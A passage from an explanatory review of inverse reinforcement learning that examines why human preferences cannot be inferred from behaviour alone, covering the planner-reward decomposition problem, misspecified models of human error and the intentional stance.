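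The reversed twin is harder to dismiss, because its length stays close to that of the sensible pair, however long that pair is. Its two extra minus signs don't necessarily make it longer, since that depends on how the program is written. For a person who avoids pain, the easiest program to write may be one that computes how much pain each action causes and then picks the action with the least. An engineer would call the pain function a cost function and consider the program normal. As a planner-reward pair, however, the same program consists of a reward function that scores pain positively and a planner that always picks the action with the lowest reward. In this example the reversed pair is shorter than the sensible one, and a robot built to maximise its reward function would hurt the person.

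### Is the sensible explanation longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that, in a reasonable language, the sensible decomposition of a human policy is not close to the minimum length. They call the conjecture informal because "sensible" has no formal definition, and they offer three kinds of evidence for it.

One reason is that human bias is complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible planner has to specify how strong this bias is for a particular person, and why it seems to affect chocolate more than wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. The indifferent and own-behaviour pairs imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the reversed own-behaviour pair implies that every action is as bad as it could be.

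Armstrong and Mindermann also note that human judges disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested people on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, their subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people describe their own values. A decomposition that a particular judge would accept must therefore contain information about the judge as well as the person.

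The paper's remaining evidence is that people have looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour for a very long time and have not found one. This is some reason to think none exists, but people also took thousands of years to find simple laws of motion.

None of this quite establishes the conjecture. Human behaviour is extremely complicated, so any program that produces it will be long. Listing biases does not show whether the sensible pair is longer than the shortest such program, because the shortest program also has to reproduce the effects of those biases. For example, it has to reproduce people's tendency to pay more for wine after thinking of a high number, whether or not it labels this as an error.

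The NeurIPS version of the paper quantifies the assumption. Let B be the information about bias that one can easily read off the sensible pair. The paper assumes that the shortest program for both the policy and B is more than 5C bits longer than the shortest program for the policy alone, where C is an allowance for simple operations. The sensible pair gives both the policy and B, so it must be about as long as the program for both. The degenerate pairs need only the policy and a few extra lines, so they are shorter.

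The NeurIPS reviewers of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), as this version was called, had the most trouble with this step. One called the assumption strong and unjustified, and suspected that the authors had chosen the factor of 5 to make the proof work, but later found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment on humans. The assumption comes close to restating the conjecture. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour already runs a sensible planner on a sensible reward function, B adds almost no length to the program and the assumption is false.

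The conjecture is false for some systems. If an engineer builds a delivery robot from a route-finding program and a list of addresses, the shortest description of its behaviour is probably that program and that list. But nobody designed the human brain as a planner with a separate reward function. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might describe how the brain works without any part that corresponds to a reward. An observer would then have to add the division into planner and reward, and the degenerate pairs do this with the least added length because they leave one side almost empty. This seems a better reason to believe the conjecture than the length of the list of biases, though it rests on a guess about brains.

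### Why more observation does not help

Two decompositions of the same policy predict the same actions with the same probabilities, so by Bayes' rule, observing those actions never changes the ratio of the decompositions' probabilities. Watching the man pace for another year does not change it. Listening to him does not change it either if the observer treats his words only as more behaviour. If he complains that he hates getting up, the indifferent planner also produces the complaint, and the own-behaviour pair includes a reward for making it.

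*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, explains why having two theories with identical predictions matters more for preferences than for physics. A theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts would fit every observation as well as general relativity does. This does little harm, since an engineer can use either theory to predict where a satellite will go. But two explanations of a person that make identical predictions can lead to very different treatment of that person. In the discussion below the post, a reader gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never taken heroin. They may want the coffee, or they may prefer not to drink it but be unable to wake up otherwise. They may not want heroin, or they may be making a mistake by not taking it, since they would behave as if they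 wanted it once they had tried it. An observer can make either explanation fit the same behaviour by changing what counts as a mistake.

Watching someone in several environments helps when the observer knows the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough (technically, if their matrices are linearly independent), the inferred reward will transfer to a new environment even when the observer cannot identify it completely. When the planner is unknown, extra environments rule out fewer planner-reward pairs. Suppose the man in the flat walks from the hall to the kitchen, but walks from the hall to the study after someone moves the doors. If his reward may mention only rooms and actions, the own-behaviour pair no longer fits, because no single indicator reward can make the greedy planner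 do both. It fits again if the description of the state includes the position of the doors. The indifferent pair fits in either case, because its planner can return whatever he did in each layout. The reversed twin of the sensible pair also fits in either case.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still cites the result as the reason methods that use only behaviour have to make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions.

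### Other measures of simplicity

Description length may be the wrong measure of simplicity because it ignores running time. The indicator reward has a short description, but to choose among ten actions, the greedy planner has to score each one, which means working out the person's policy ten times. A measure that also counts running time ought to penalise this. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that it would make no difference to the indifferent pair, which runs the policy only once. They add that the own-behaviour pair can also avoid the penalty if its planner can read the program that computes the reward. The planner can then recognise an indicator reward, extract the policy inside it, and run that once.

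Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't work either, because the own-behaviour pair has a very short planner and the indifferent pair has the shortest possible reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally long would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an explanation that uses different pairs in different states can still satisfy this rule. For the man, such an explanation could use the indifferent pair at the desk and the own-behaviour pair at the door. It would have the same planner and rewards as the sensible explanation, except that staying at the desk would score 0 instead of 1. Without that reward, a robot would not know that it should help him stay.

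The choice of language sets the size of c. The NeurIPS reviewer who doubted the assumption about B also noted that the paper gives no upper limit for the corresponding constant. If that constant is large, very many other pairs could be simpler than the degenerate ones. The language also affects whether the conjecture is true. We could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible decomposition of a certain person. The basic operations would be as short to write as before, so Proposition 7 would still hold, but the sensible pair would be the shortest and Occam's razor would select it. People may think in something like this language. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that judging other people's mistakes feels easy for the same reason that social skills do, although both are very hard to write as a program. An observer who uses a human vocabulary is then making assumptions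 about people, even if the resulting explanations are short.

In machine learning, the usual way to prefer simple models is *regularisation*, which penalises complicated models during training. Introducing Armstrong's post on an early version of the argument, Shah notes that the proof applies to description length and does not clearly carry over to such penalties. He still takes the proof as a sign that they would fail too.

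### Restricting the planner

The one-line proof relies on a planner that ignores its reward function, which is an odd thing to call a planner. We could define an agent so that its planner must respond to its reward, meaning that a different reward function would sometimes lead to a different policy. This definition excludes the indifferent pair but keeps the own-behaviour pair, because the greedy planner follows whatever reward we give it. It also keeps every reversed pair whose original planner responds to its reward, because doing the opposite of what R recommends is also a response to R.

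A weak requirement that the planner respond to its reward is easy to evade. A planner that returns "always move" for 80 of the 81 reward functions and "always stay" for the last responds to its reward, but still lets any of the 80 explain the man's pacing. If we require a response in every state, we lose the sensible explanation, since the man's compulsion makes him leave the desk regardless of what he wants. The woman with the tremor would fail this stricter requirement for a similar reason. So the requirement would have to be a matter of degree, and someone would have to decide how much of a person's behaviour may be unresponsive to reward.

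Excluding the indifferent pair in advance also works badly on things that have no goals. A stone falls whatever reward function we attach to it, so the indifferent pair is the right answer. An observer who has excluded that pair has to conclude that the stone wants something. Armstrong's post describes a device that falls between things with goals and things without them. It keeps pressing one of two buttons, and changes to the other whenever an outsider presses a switch. We could describe the outsider as forcing the device away from what it wants, as freeing it to do what it wants, or as changing what it wants. We know the device's entire program, but we can't use it to choose between these descriptions.

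A stronger requirement is that the planner be competent. A comment on *reward learning summary*, a short post that sums up the argument, proposes judging a planner by the average reward it would obtain on randomly chosen reward functions. In the desk-and-door world, suppose a coin flip sets each of the four scores to 0 or 1. The greedy planner then earns 0.75 per step on average, a planner that always moves earns 0.5, and the reversed greedy planner earns 0.25. A prior that strongly favours planners with high averages makes the indifferent pair unlikely and the reversed pair even less likely.

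The own-behaviour pair passes this test. Its planner is greedy, and the man gets the highest possible reward for moving. Under the sensible explanation he gets only 4.74 out of 10, because his compulsion keeps taking him away from his desk. If we judge explanations only by how competent they make the person, the best one treats any mistake as intentional.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested combining competence with a short reward function and a fast planner. Kosoy's definition of goal-directedness also combines skill with simplicity of the goal. A limit on the reward's length excludes the driver's indicator reward, which has to contain a whole route-finding program, but allows the sensible reward, which contains only her address. The limit can't distinguish between the reward tables for the man at the desk, because they are all equally short. The commenter also warned that such a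 rule tends to pick out simple things that are useful for many purposes. For example, someone who works, saves and bargains is good at getting money, and money is easier to define than whatever they want it for.

Another reader thought a few obvious tests would be enough in practice. That morning they had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which is evidence against any theory that they wanted the opposite of what they seemed to want. Armstrong agreed that such tests remove many reward functions, including the ones in his post. But each such fact supplies at most one bit of information, and he thought a great many wrong reward functions simpler than the right one would remain. Neither could show how many tests would be enough.

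Shah raised a different objection. Suppose human activity makes a terrible future more likely than random behavior would, through effects nobody yet understands. A system that assumed people are better than random at getting what they want would have to conclude that they want that future.

Even when people are competent, opposite goals can lead to the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house and only one possible hand for Bob would beat it. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. In this situation, one reward function is the negative of the other, and calling is sensible under both. The two explanations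 differ in what Alice believes about Bob's cards, which her call does not reveal.

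## What preferences are inferred when the model of a person's errors is wrong?

Practical methods avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result by fixing the planner in advance. Most assume a Boltzmann-rational person, and a few add a bias such as short-sightedness. Behaviour then gives information about the reward, because the planner can't be adjusted to make any reward fit. But no real person chooses exactly as any of these planners does, a mismatch researchers call *misspecification*. An observer who assumes the wrong kind of error will count some of a person's real errors as preferences.

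### Why unlimited data does not supply the missing model

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, isolates this difficulty by assuming that the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must then find a reasonable approximation, in any reasonable form, to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* and argues that it is still wide open, and very hard even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

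Christiano's argument depends on what the inferred goal is for. If a machine only has to match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better, and the table is already perfectly accurate. To do better than the expert, a machine also needs a model of the expert's errors. Suppose a chess player often loses her queen. A perfect model predicts every loss, and a machine that follows the model loses its queen too. To play better on her behalf, the machine must know whether these losses are blunders or a style of play that she enjoys. The error model, which Christiano calls "the main affair", specifies which parts of her behaviour to discard and which to keep.

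Ordinary machine learning selects models by predictive accuracy, so it can't distinguish between the two accounts of the chess player, which predict the same moves. Christiano also doubts that anyone can write the error model by hand. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so the most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which is not what we mean by a person's values. He expects that describing every way people fail to pursue fixed goals rationally would be about as hard as describing all human behaviour. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

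A reader of the post gave an example of what a bad error model does. A man is given the choice to shoot himself in the foot and declines. Someone then asks him whether a certain distant digit of pi is even, and will shoot him in the foot if he answers wrongly. He guesses wrong. An observer who assumes that people choose optimally must assume he could have worked out the digit, and so has to conclude that he likes being shot in the foot when people ask him about mathematics. If the observer instead assumes that the man's computing power is limited, both choices are consistent with not wanting to be shot in the foot.

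The reader proposed modelling people as optimisers with limited time and memory, so that their easy choices count for more than their hard ones. Others in the discussion agreed that people have such limits, but replied that the open question is how to model them. Limited computing power explains the wrong answer about pi, but not why someone smokes despite understanding the risks and wanting to stop.

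Another commenter thought we may not need a complete model of human error. We could give people more and more information and time to think, and extrapolate from how their choices change. Or we could model only the limitations that matter for catastrophic decisions, and accept that a machine won't be able to infer whether people would like a new city to resemble New York or Jakarta. Either plan would make the task smaller, but the first assumes that further thought removes more mistakes than it adds, and the second requires someone to judge which limitations could lead to a catastrophe.

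### Wrong assumptions about actions, knowledge and plans

Besides misjudging a person's errors of reasoning, an observer can misjudge their actions, information or long-term plans. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine learning researchers, describe how these mistakes also lead the observer to infer false preferences.

If an observer wrongly believes that someone could have taken an action, it may infer that they place a high value on not taking it. An observer working from recordings must also identify which events are actions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of two pilots in which one is attacked and hits back by reflex. Labelling the blow as an action involves a contentious assumption about whether it reveals his values. The inference program can't correct this assumption because it never observes the mental processes that led to the blow.

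It is just as easy to be wrong about what a person knows. Someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed may seem to want a walk. A model that includes the person's beliefs can account for this mistake, but forgetting is harder to model. A person who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it may appear to want to reset passwords. The usual models of limited knowledge do not help much here, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

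Long-term plans are hard to infer by comparing predictive accuracy, because accuracy barely depends on them. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A program that models the goal correctly could reach 100%, but a few small mistakes about how the plan works would bring it below 99%, and choosing the more accurate program would then mean choosing the wrong explanation.

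Knowing a person's goal may not help to predict details, such as which boring task the person does next. Steinhardt and Evans call it reasonable to expect that it would, but they give a counterexample from the study of language. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet the most successful language models of the time treated text as a plain sequence and predicted the next word better than models built on trees. They add that the available data rarely cover a whole plan. An internet company may know that a student read course notes every evening without knowing that she later passed the exam and got an internship.

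### Procrastination and temptation

Steinhardt and Evans work through one bias in detail. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Working gives her a reward of -1 on the day she does it, and finishing gives her a reward R, which falls very slightly with each day of delay. If she were fully rational, she would either write the paper on the first day or never write it. Under a rational-agent model, one idle day is therefore evidence that R is less than 1.

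*Hyperbolic discounting*, a standard account of human impatience, leads to a different conclusion. It divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, R is 2.5 (ignoring the slight fall), and the reward arrives the day after Alice works. Today, she values working immediately at −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33, so she waits. The next morning she does the same calculation and waits again. On the last day she can't wait any longer, and 0.25 is better than nothing, so she writes the paper. Any R between 2 and 3 produces the same nine days. She values the paper at more than twice the effort of writing it, but under the rational-agent model its inferred value is less than that effort.

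Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on this problem with two models. The first treated Alice as rational apart from random noise. After six idle days, it gave a very high probability that she did not care about the paper. When she finished the paper on the last day, the estimate of R jumped back to about its starting value, because the model could now fit her actions only as extremely noisy behaviour. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting as well as noise, and it never gave a high probability that she did not care.

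Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already modelled agents that combine hyperbolic discounting with false beliefs. Their agent chooses an action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(α × EU), where α plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann formula. The expected utility is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

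Here U is the undiscounted utility, d is the delay from the present, and the average is over the next state s′ and the next action a′. When the agent acts, d is 0. The result depends on what the agent expects its later self to do. A *naive* agent assumes its later self will weigh the options as it does now, so it predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1. A *sophisticated* agent knows its later self will treat that moment as the present, so it predicts a′ using a delay of 0.

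The difference matters when someone has to walk past a temptation. Suppose k is 1, and a woman values a vegetarian café at 15 and a doughnut at 6. The doughnut shop is three steps away, and the café is two steps beyond it. At the start, the café is worth 15/6, or 2.5, and the doughnut 6/4, or 1.5, so if she is naive, she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café 15/3, or 5, so she goes in. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this at the start. If a seven-step route to the café avoids the shop, she takes it, because the café is still worth 15/8, or about 1.9, which is more than the doughnut's 1.5.

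An observer can use the naive walker's path to infer her preferences. In the team's version, another branch of the same doughnut chain stood closer to her starting point, so her path was inefficient whichever food she wanted. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, since she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. There are other possible explanations for the longer route. It also passes a noodle shop, and if that shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles without knowing it was closed. The team's program assigns a probability to each combination of utilities, beliefs and biases that could explain her path.

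In one case, the data showed the same person eating doughnuts twice and going to the café once, by the longer route. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The team's program, which includes temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café.

The team then asked people to interpret the same paths. In one experiment, 120 participants saw earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café and then rated explanations, and the highest ratings went to giving in to temptation and avoiding it. In another, participants saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, as the program predicted. For the three trips, 54% of 50 participants thought that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage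 points, so the range includes an even split, and the usual formula for a 95% interval with 50 people gives a margin of 14. The result shows that many people do not equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one, but it does not establish that most people would infer a preference for the café.

Human judgement is also a limited standard, since people may share a wrong idea of what a stranger wants. The authors name finding an alternative as a priority. The program can discover temptation only because its designers included it among the possible biases. If someone takes the long way round for a reason the designers left out, the program will attribute the detour to one of the reasons they included.

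### When a small error in the model stays small

Since no list of biases will ever be complete, it matters whether a nearly correct model of a person gives a nearly correct reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one. In both, a list of numbers, θ, specifies the reward function. The true list is θ*, and the person follows a policy π*. The observer assumes a different policy, π̃, and chooses the list θ̃ that makes the observed actions most probable under π̃.

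The theorems measure how wrong the assumption is by its *KL divergence* from the person's behaviour. To calculate it, we divide the true probability of each action by its probability under the model, take the logarithm, and average over the actions the person takes. The divergence is zero if the true probabilities and the model's are the same.

The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously. For any assumed model and any set of observations, we can construct a person whose behaviour stays as close to the model as we like, in every state and for every possible reward, while the inferred θ̃ is badly wrong. Hong and colleagues claim that the squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidates. That can't be true when θ̃ lies in the middle of the range, where the squared error is at most a quarter of that squared distance, but this is still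 a very large error.

In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, a person can choose any setting from 0 to 1, as on a dial. People with θ near 0 prefer low settings, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. We see a single setting of exactly 1, so under the Boltzmann model we infer that θ is near 1. But people with θ near 0 might also greatly overestimate the value of a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, they hardly ever choose a setting inside it, and their behaviour barely differs from the model's predictions. The probability density of their choices is still highest there, so under the correct model the same observation would point to a θ near 0. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

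Their encouraging theorem adds an assumption, *strong log-concavity*. For some constant c above zero, every state s, every action a and any two lists θ and θ′ must satisfy

log π(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π(a | s; θ) + ∇log π(a | s; θ) · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, must therefore be a single hill that curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Hong and colleagues claim that the reward error then satisfies

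average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the divergence is an average over the states that the person visits, calculated at the true reward. Their printed proof drops a term on the grounds that it is a KL divergence and so can't be negative. The actions in that term come from the true reward instead of the inferred one, so it can be negative. With unlimited data, however, a shorter argument gives the same bound. The observer's θ̃ is the list at which the divergence between the person and the model is smallest. Because of the curvature, the divergence at θ* must exceed this minimum by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖², and since the minimum can't be below zero, the bound follows.

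We can check the bound on the canteen customer who takes lentil soup on 70% of days. Suppose the true difference in reward is 1.2. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 then predicts lentil on 77% of days, which gives a divergence of 0.0124. The observer infers a difference of 0.85, a squared error of 0.124. For a choice between two options, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the model allows, where p is the probability of choosing one of them. If the observer considers differences between −1.2 and 1.2, c is 0.178 and the bound is 0.140, just above the squared error.

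The bound is much weaker when people are nearly certain of their choices. Suppose a man's true reward for locking his front door would make a Boltzmann chooser forget to lock it on one morning in 10,000, but he forgets on one in 1,000. The divergence is 0.0014, and the observer infers a reward difference of 6.9 instead of 9.2. This error is more than six times as large as the error for the soup, although the divergence is about a ninth as large. Here c is at most 0.0001, so 2/c is at least 20,000.

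Some reasonable behaviour violates the assumption. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of going up therefore has two peaks as θ varies. When someone goes up, a slight change in the model can move the best estimate of θ from one end of its range to the other.

For particular biases they derive limits on the divergence itself. If a person plans with a discount factor γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

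2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

This bound is informative only for fairly short-sighted people. With two actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, it allows a divergence of up to 200. At that divergence, the model would typically give the person's actions a probability e²⁰⁰ times too low.

The case for optimism therefore depends mainly on the experiments. In three simulated grids, an agent could go past dangerous lava to reach a distant goal or stop at a closer point for a smaller reward, and its moves did not go as intended 30% of the time. Some agents underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. The team also trained a program to imitate ten people playing a spacecraft landing game, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and then made the observer's model gradually more like that program. In every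 case, better models of behaviour led to smaller reward errors, and no small modelling error caused a very large reward error.

These are easy tests, because the observer had to infer only one number. In the grids, it was the reward at the goal, which the observer already knew was at least as high as the reward at the stopping point. In the game, it was the position of the landing pad. The observer could not have inferred that the players wanted to crash, because none of the reward functions it considered rewarded crashing.

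### Which errors leave the preferences intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask exactly how a person's policy may differ from three standard models (exact optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum entropy) before using each model leads to faulty inferences. Suppose the observer assumes that the person turns a reward function into a policy using planner f, but the person uses planner g and has reward function R. The observer sees the policy g(R) and may infer any reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The wrong assumption is harmless if every such R′ agrees with R in the respects that matter for the inferred reward's intended use.

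Suppose we only want R′ to have the same optimal policies as R in the environment where we observed the person. For the Boltzmann model, we can work out the condition directly. The model takes a person's most frequent action in each state to be the best one, so R′ has the same optimal policies as R exactly when

argmaxₐ π(a | s) = argmaxₐ Q*(s, a) for every state s

Here π is the person's policy and Q* gives the true values of actions. The condition says that, in each state, the actions the person takes most often must be exactly those with the highest true value. It can hold even if the person is careful about pensions and careless about soup, or does not follow an exponential rule. It fails for the woman whose hand shakes on nine reaches out of ten, if the observer counts shaking as an action, and for the person who smokes every day and wishes to quit.

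Inference that assumes exact optimality is much less tolerant of mistakes. It treats a single rare slip as one of the person's best options, and even flawless behaviour is consistent with a reward that is zero everywhere.

Even with the Boltzmann model, being wrong about a person's errors matters much more if the observer needs to know how much better one option is than another. Suppose someone chooses the best of three dishes 60% of the time, the second best 30% and the worst 10%, whatever the gaps between them. With β at 1, the observer infers that the second dish is 0.69 below the best and the worst is 1.79 below it. A waiter then offers a choice between the second dish and a coin toss between the best and the worst. On the inferred values, the coin toss averages 0.90 below the best, so the observer recommends the second dish. If the dishes are really worth 10, 1 and 0 to this person,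 the coin toss is worth 5 and the second dish only 1, so the advice is bad even though the observer ranked the dishes correctly.

Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how far the inferred reward is from the true one, rather than only whether the two are equivalent. It concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The paper examines two sources of misspecification in detail: small changes in the observed policy and wrong values for the model's parameters. The man who forgets to lock his door is an example of the first.

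A wrong discount factor illustrates the second. Suppose a woman would be equally happy with a small treat today or a holiday in 100 days, and her discount factor is 0.99 per day. The holiday is then worth 2.7 treats to her. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.98 infers that it is worth 7.5. If the robot later has to choose for her between a holiday and five treats on the same day, it will choose the holiday, although she would rather have the treats.

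These warnings are compatible with the encouraging theorem of Hong and colleagues. That theorem bounds the error for a fixed c, but c can be arbitrarily close to zero when people are almost certain of their choices or when the reward function hardly affects what they do, so no single bound holds for all people and environments. Hong and colleagues also average over the states that a person visits and assume that correct modelling would identify the reward uniquely, while a worst-case analysis has to include unusual people and rarely visited states. The Boltzmann model can also identify the best action while getting the size of every reward wrong, so whether it looks robust can depend on the standard used.

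Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), brings the results of both papers together. He stresses that they concern behavioural models rather than particular algorithms, so a better algorithm based on the same model has the same limits. He also notes that researchers can already see differences between data from real people and data simulated under the standard assumptions.

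### Observing someone who is still learning

Most of these models assume that a person's policy stays the same over time. Someone new to a film service may watch several romances before discovering that they prefer thrillers, and an observer who assumes a fixed policy will infer a taste for romance. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what they like, in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. In their setting, the learner sees the reward for each choice, but the observer sees only the choices.

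They consider two types of learner. A *no-regret* learner's average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, falls towards zero over time. A *Boltzmann* learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using reward estimates that gradually become accurate. The first row of the table is about the value the observer would lose by acting on its inferences, and the other rows are about how close those inferences are to the truth.

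| What the observer tries to get right | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | guaranteed | proof of the conjectured rate still missing |
| Choice probabilities | impossible in general | proof of the conjectured rate still missing |
| Size of the rewards | impossible in general | guaranteed |

In the impossibility proof, suppose a diner orders lentil soup every day. She has no regret if lentil is worth 1 to her and everything else is worth 0, or if she likes all the soups equally. Each day, the observer's estimate must be far from at least one of these two reward functions, so the observer's total error grows in proportion to the number of days.

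The guarantee for the best action is just as simple but not very informative. The observer predicts an indicator reward, which is 1 for the learner's last action and 0 for every other action. If all true rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on this prediction loses at most 1 more in total than the learner. But this observer is only copying the learner one step behind. The own-behaviour pair passes this test without containing any information about what the learner wants in other circumstances.

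A Boltzmann learner reveals more because it never stops making mistakes, and it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and estimates the action's reward by dividing the logarithm of that frequency by β. If the total error in the learner's own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than that, and its average error shrinks towards zero. For a single repeated choice, an observer that acts on its estimates loses at most twice its largest reward error, but how quickly this loss falls is an open question.

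This guarantee applies only after the learner has tried every action, and it gets weaker as the rarest action becomes rarer. The observer must also know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model does not capture the limited rationality of real people. Some people never become either type of learner. For example, if a diner tries the tomato soup once, on a day when the cook has burnt it, and avoids it afterwards, her regret may never fall to zero and her estimate of the soup may never improve.

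### Demonstrations in several environments

Watching a person in different environments can show which parts of an inferred reward function carry over to new ones. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments. Their program collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then collects more where its uncertainty about the reward matters most. In their tests, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally useful reward function.

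Their main results assume that the demonstrator fits the maximum-entropy model exactly, but they also analyse a demonstrator who does not quite fit. After n rounds, acting on the inferred reward in any of the available environments loses at most roughly

(a term that shrinks about as fast as 1/n) + ε

where ε is the largest amount that the demonstrator's own behaviour loses in any of these environments, by the standard of the true reward. More demonstrations reduce the first term and leave ε unchanged. The inferred reward is therefore guaranteed to serve the person about as well as their own behaviour does. Christiano's difficulty begins at this point, because he wants a machine that can do better than the person.

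The result also restricts the demonstrator's errors. There must be a single reward function, close to the true one, for which the maximum-entropy model exactly predicts the demonstrator's behavior in every environment. This is true of someone who is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task, or who chooses a little more randomly than the observer assumed. Someone who gives in to temptation only when the doughnut shop is on the way generally does not meet this condition.

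The proof also defines "close" strictly, allowing a distance of at most 1/(ηBH(H + 1)), where η is the counterpart of β, B limits the size of the features that describe each step, and H is the number of steps in a demonstration. In the experiments of Villin and colleagues, η was 20, B was 1 and H was 100, so the limit was about five millionths, on a scale where the true reward has a length of at most 1. The method may well tolerate larger errors in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

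All these guarantees compare an inferred reward with a true one, so they do not apply when the observed system has no true reward. For example, a Boltzmann model with a high β and a reward for being lower down predicts a stone's fall almost perfectly. Because the model's divergence from the stone's behaviour is close to zero, the observer cannot tell from the fit that the stone does not want anything.

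## When is a system better described as an agent than as a mechanism?

A reward for being lower down fits the motion of a falling stone, but Newtonian physics fits it better. The reward accounts only for the direction of the fall, while physics also gives the stone's speed and explains why a thrown stone follows a parabola. This suggests defining an agent as a system that we can predict better, or describe more briefly, by its goals than by its mechanism.

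### Dennett's stances

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to its physical make-up. In the *design stance*, we assume that it works as its designer intended, which lets us predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

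The intentional stance can be a very efficient way to predict behavior. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman on the phone repeats that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way.

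Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. They introduce it with three examples from Dennett. A stone is easier to predict with physics. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The intentional stance works better for a game-playing computer. Their example is the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays well even without searching ahead, and its goal of winning at Go is much simpler to describe than its mechanism, which is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

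Dennett saw that the intentional stance also works on things that are plainly not agents. The lectern in his lecture room, for example, behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He excludes the lectern because describing it this way doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew it would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The same objection applies to an indicator reward, which an observer can write down only after learning what the agent does.

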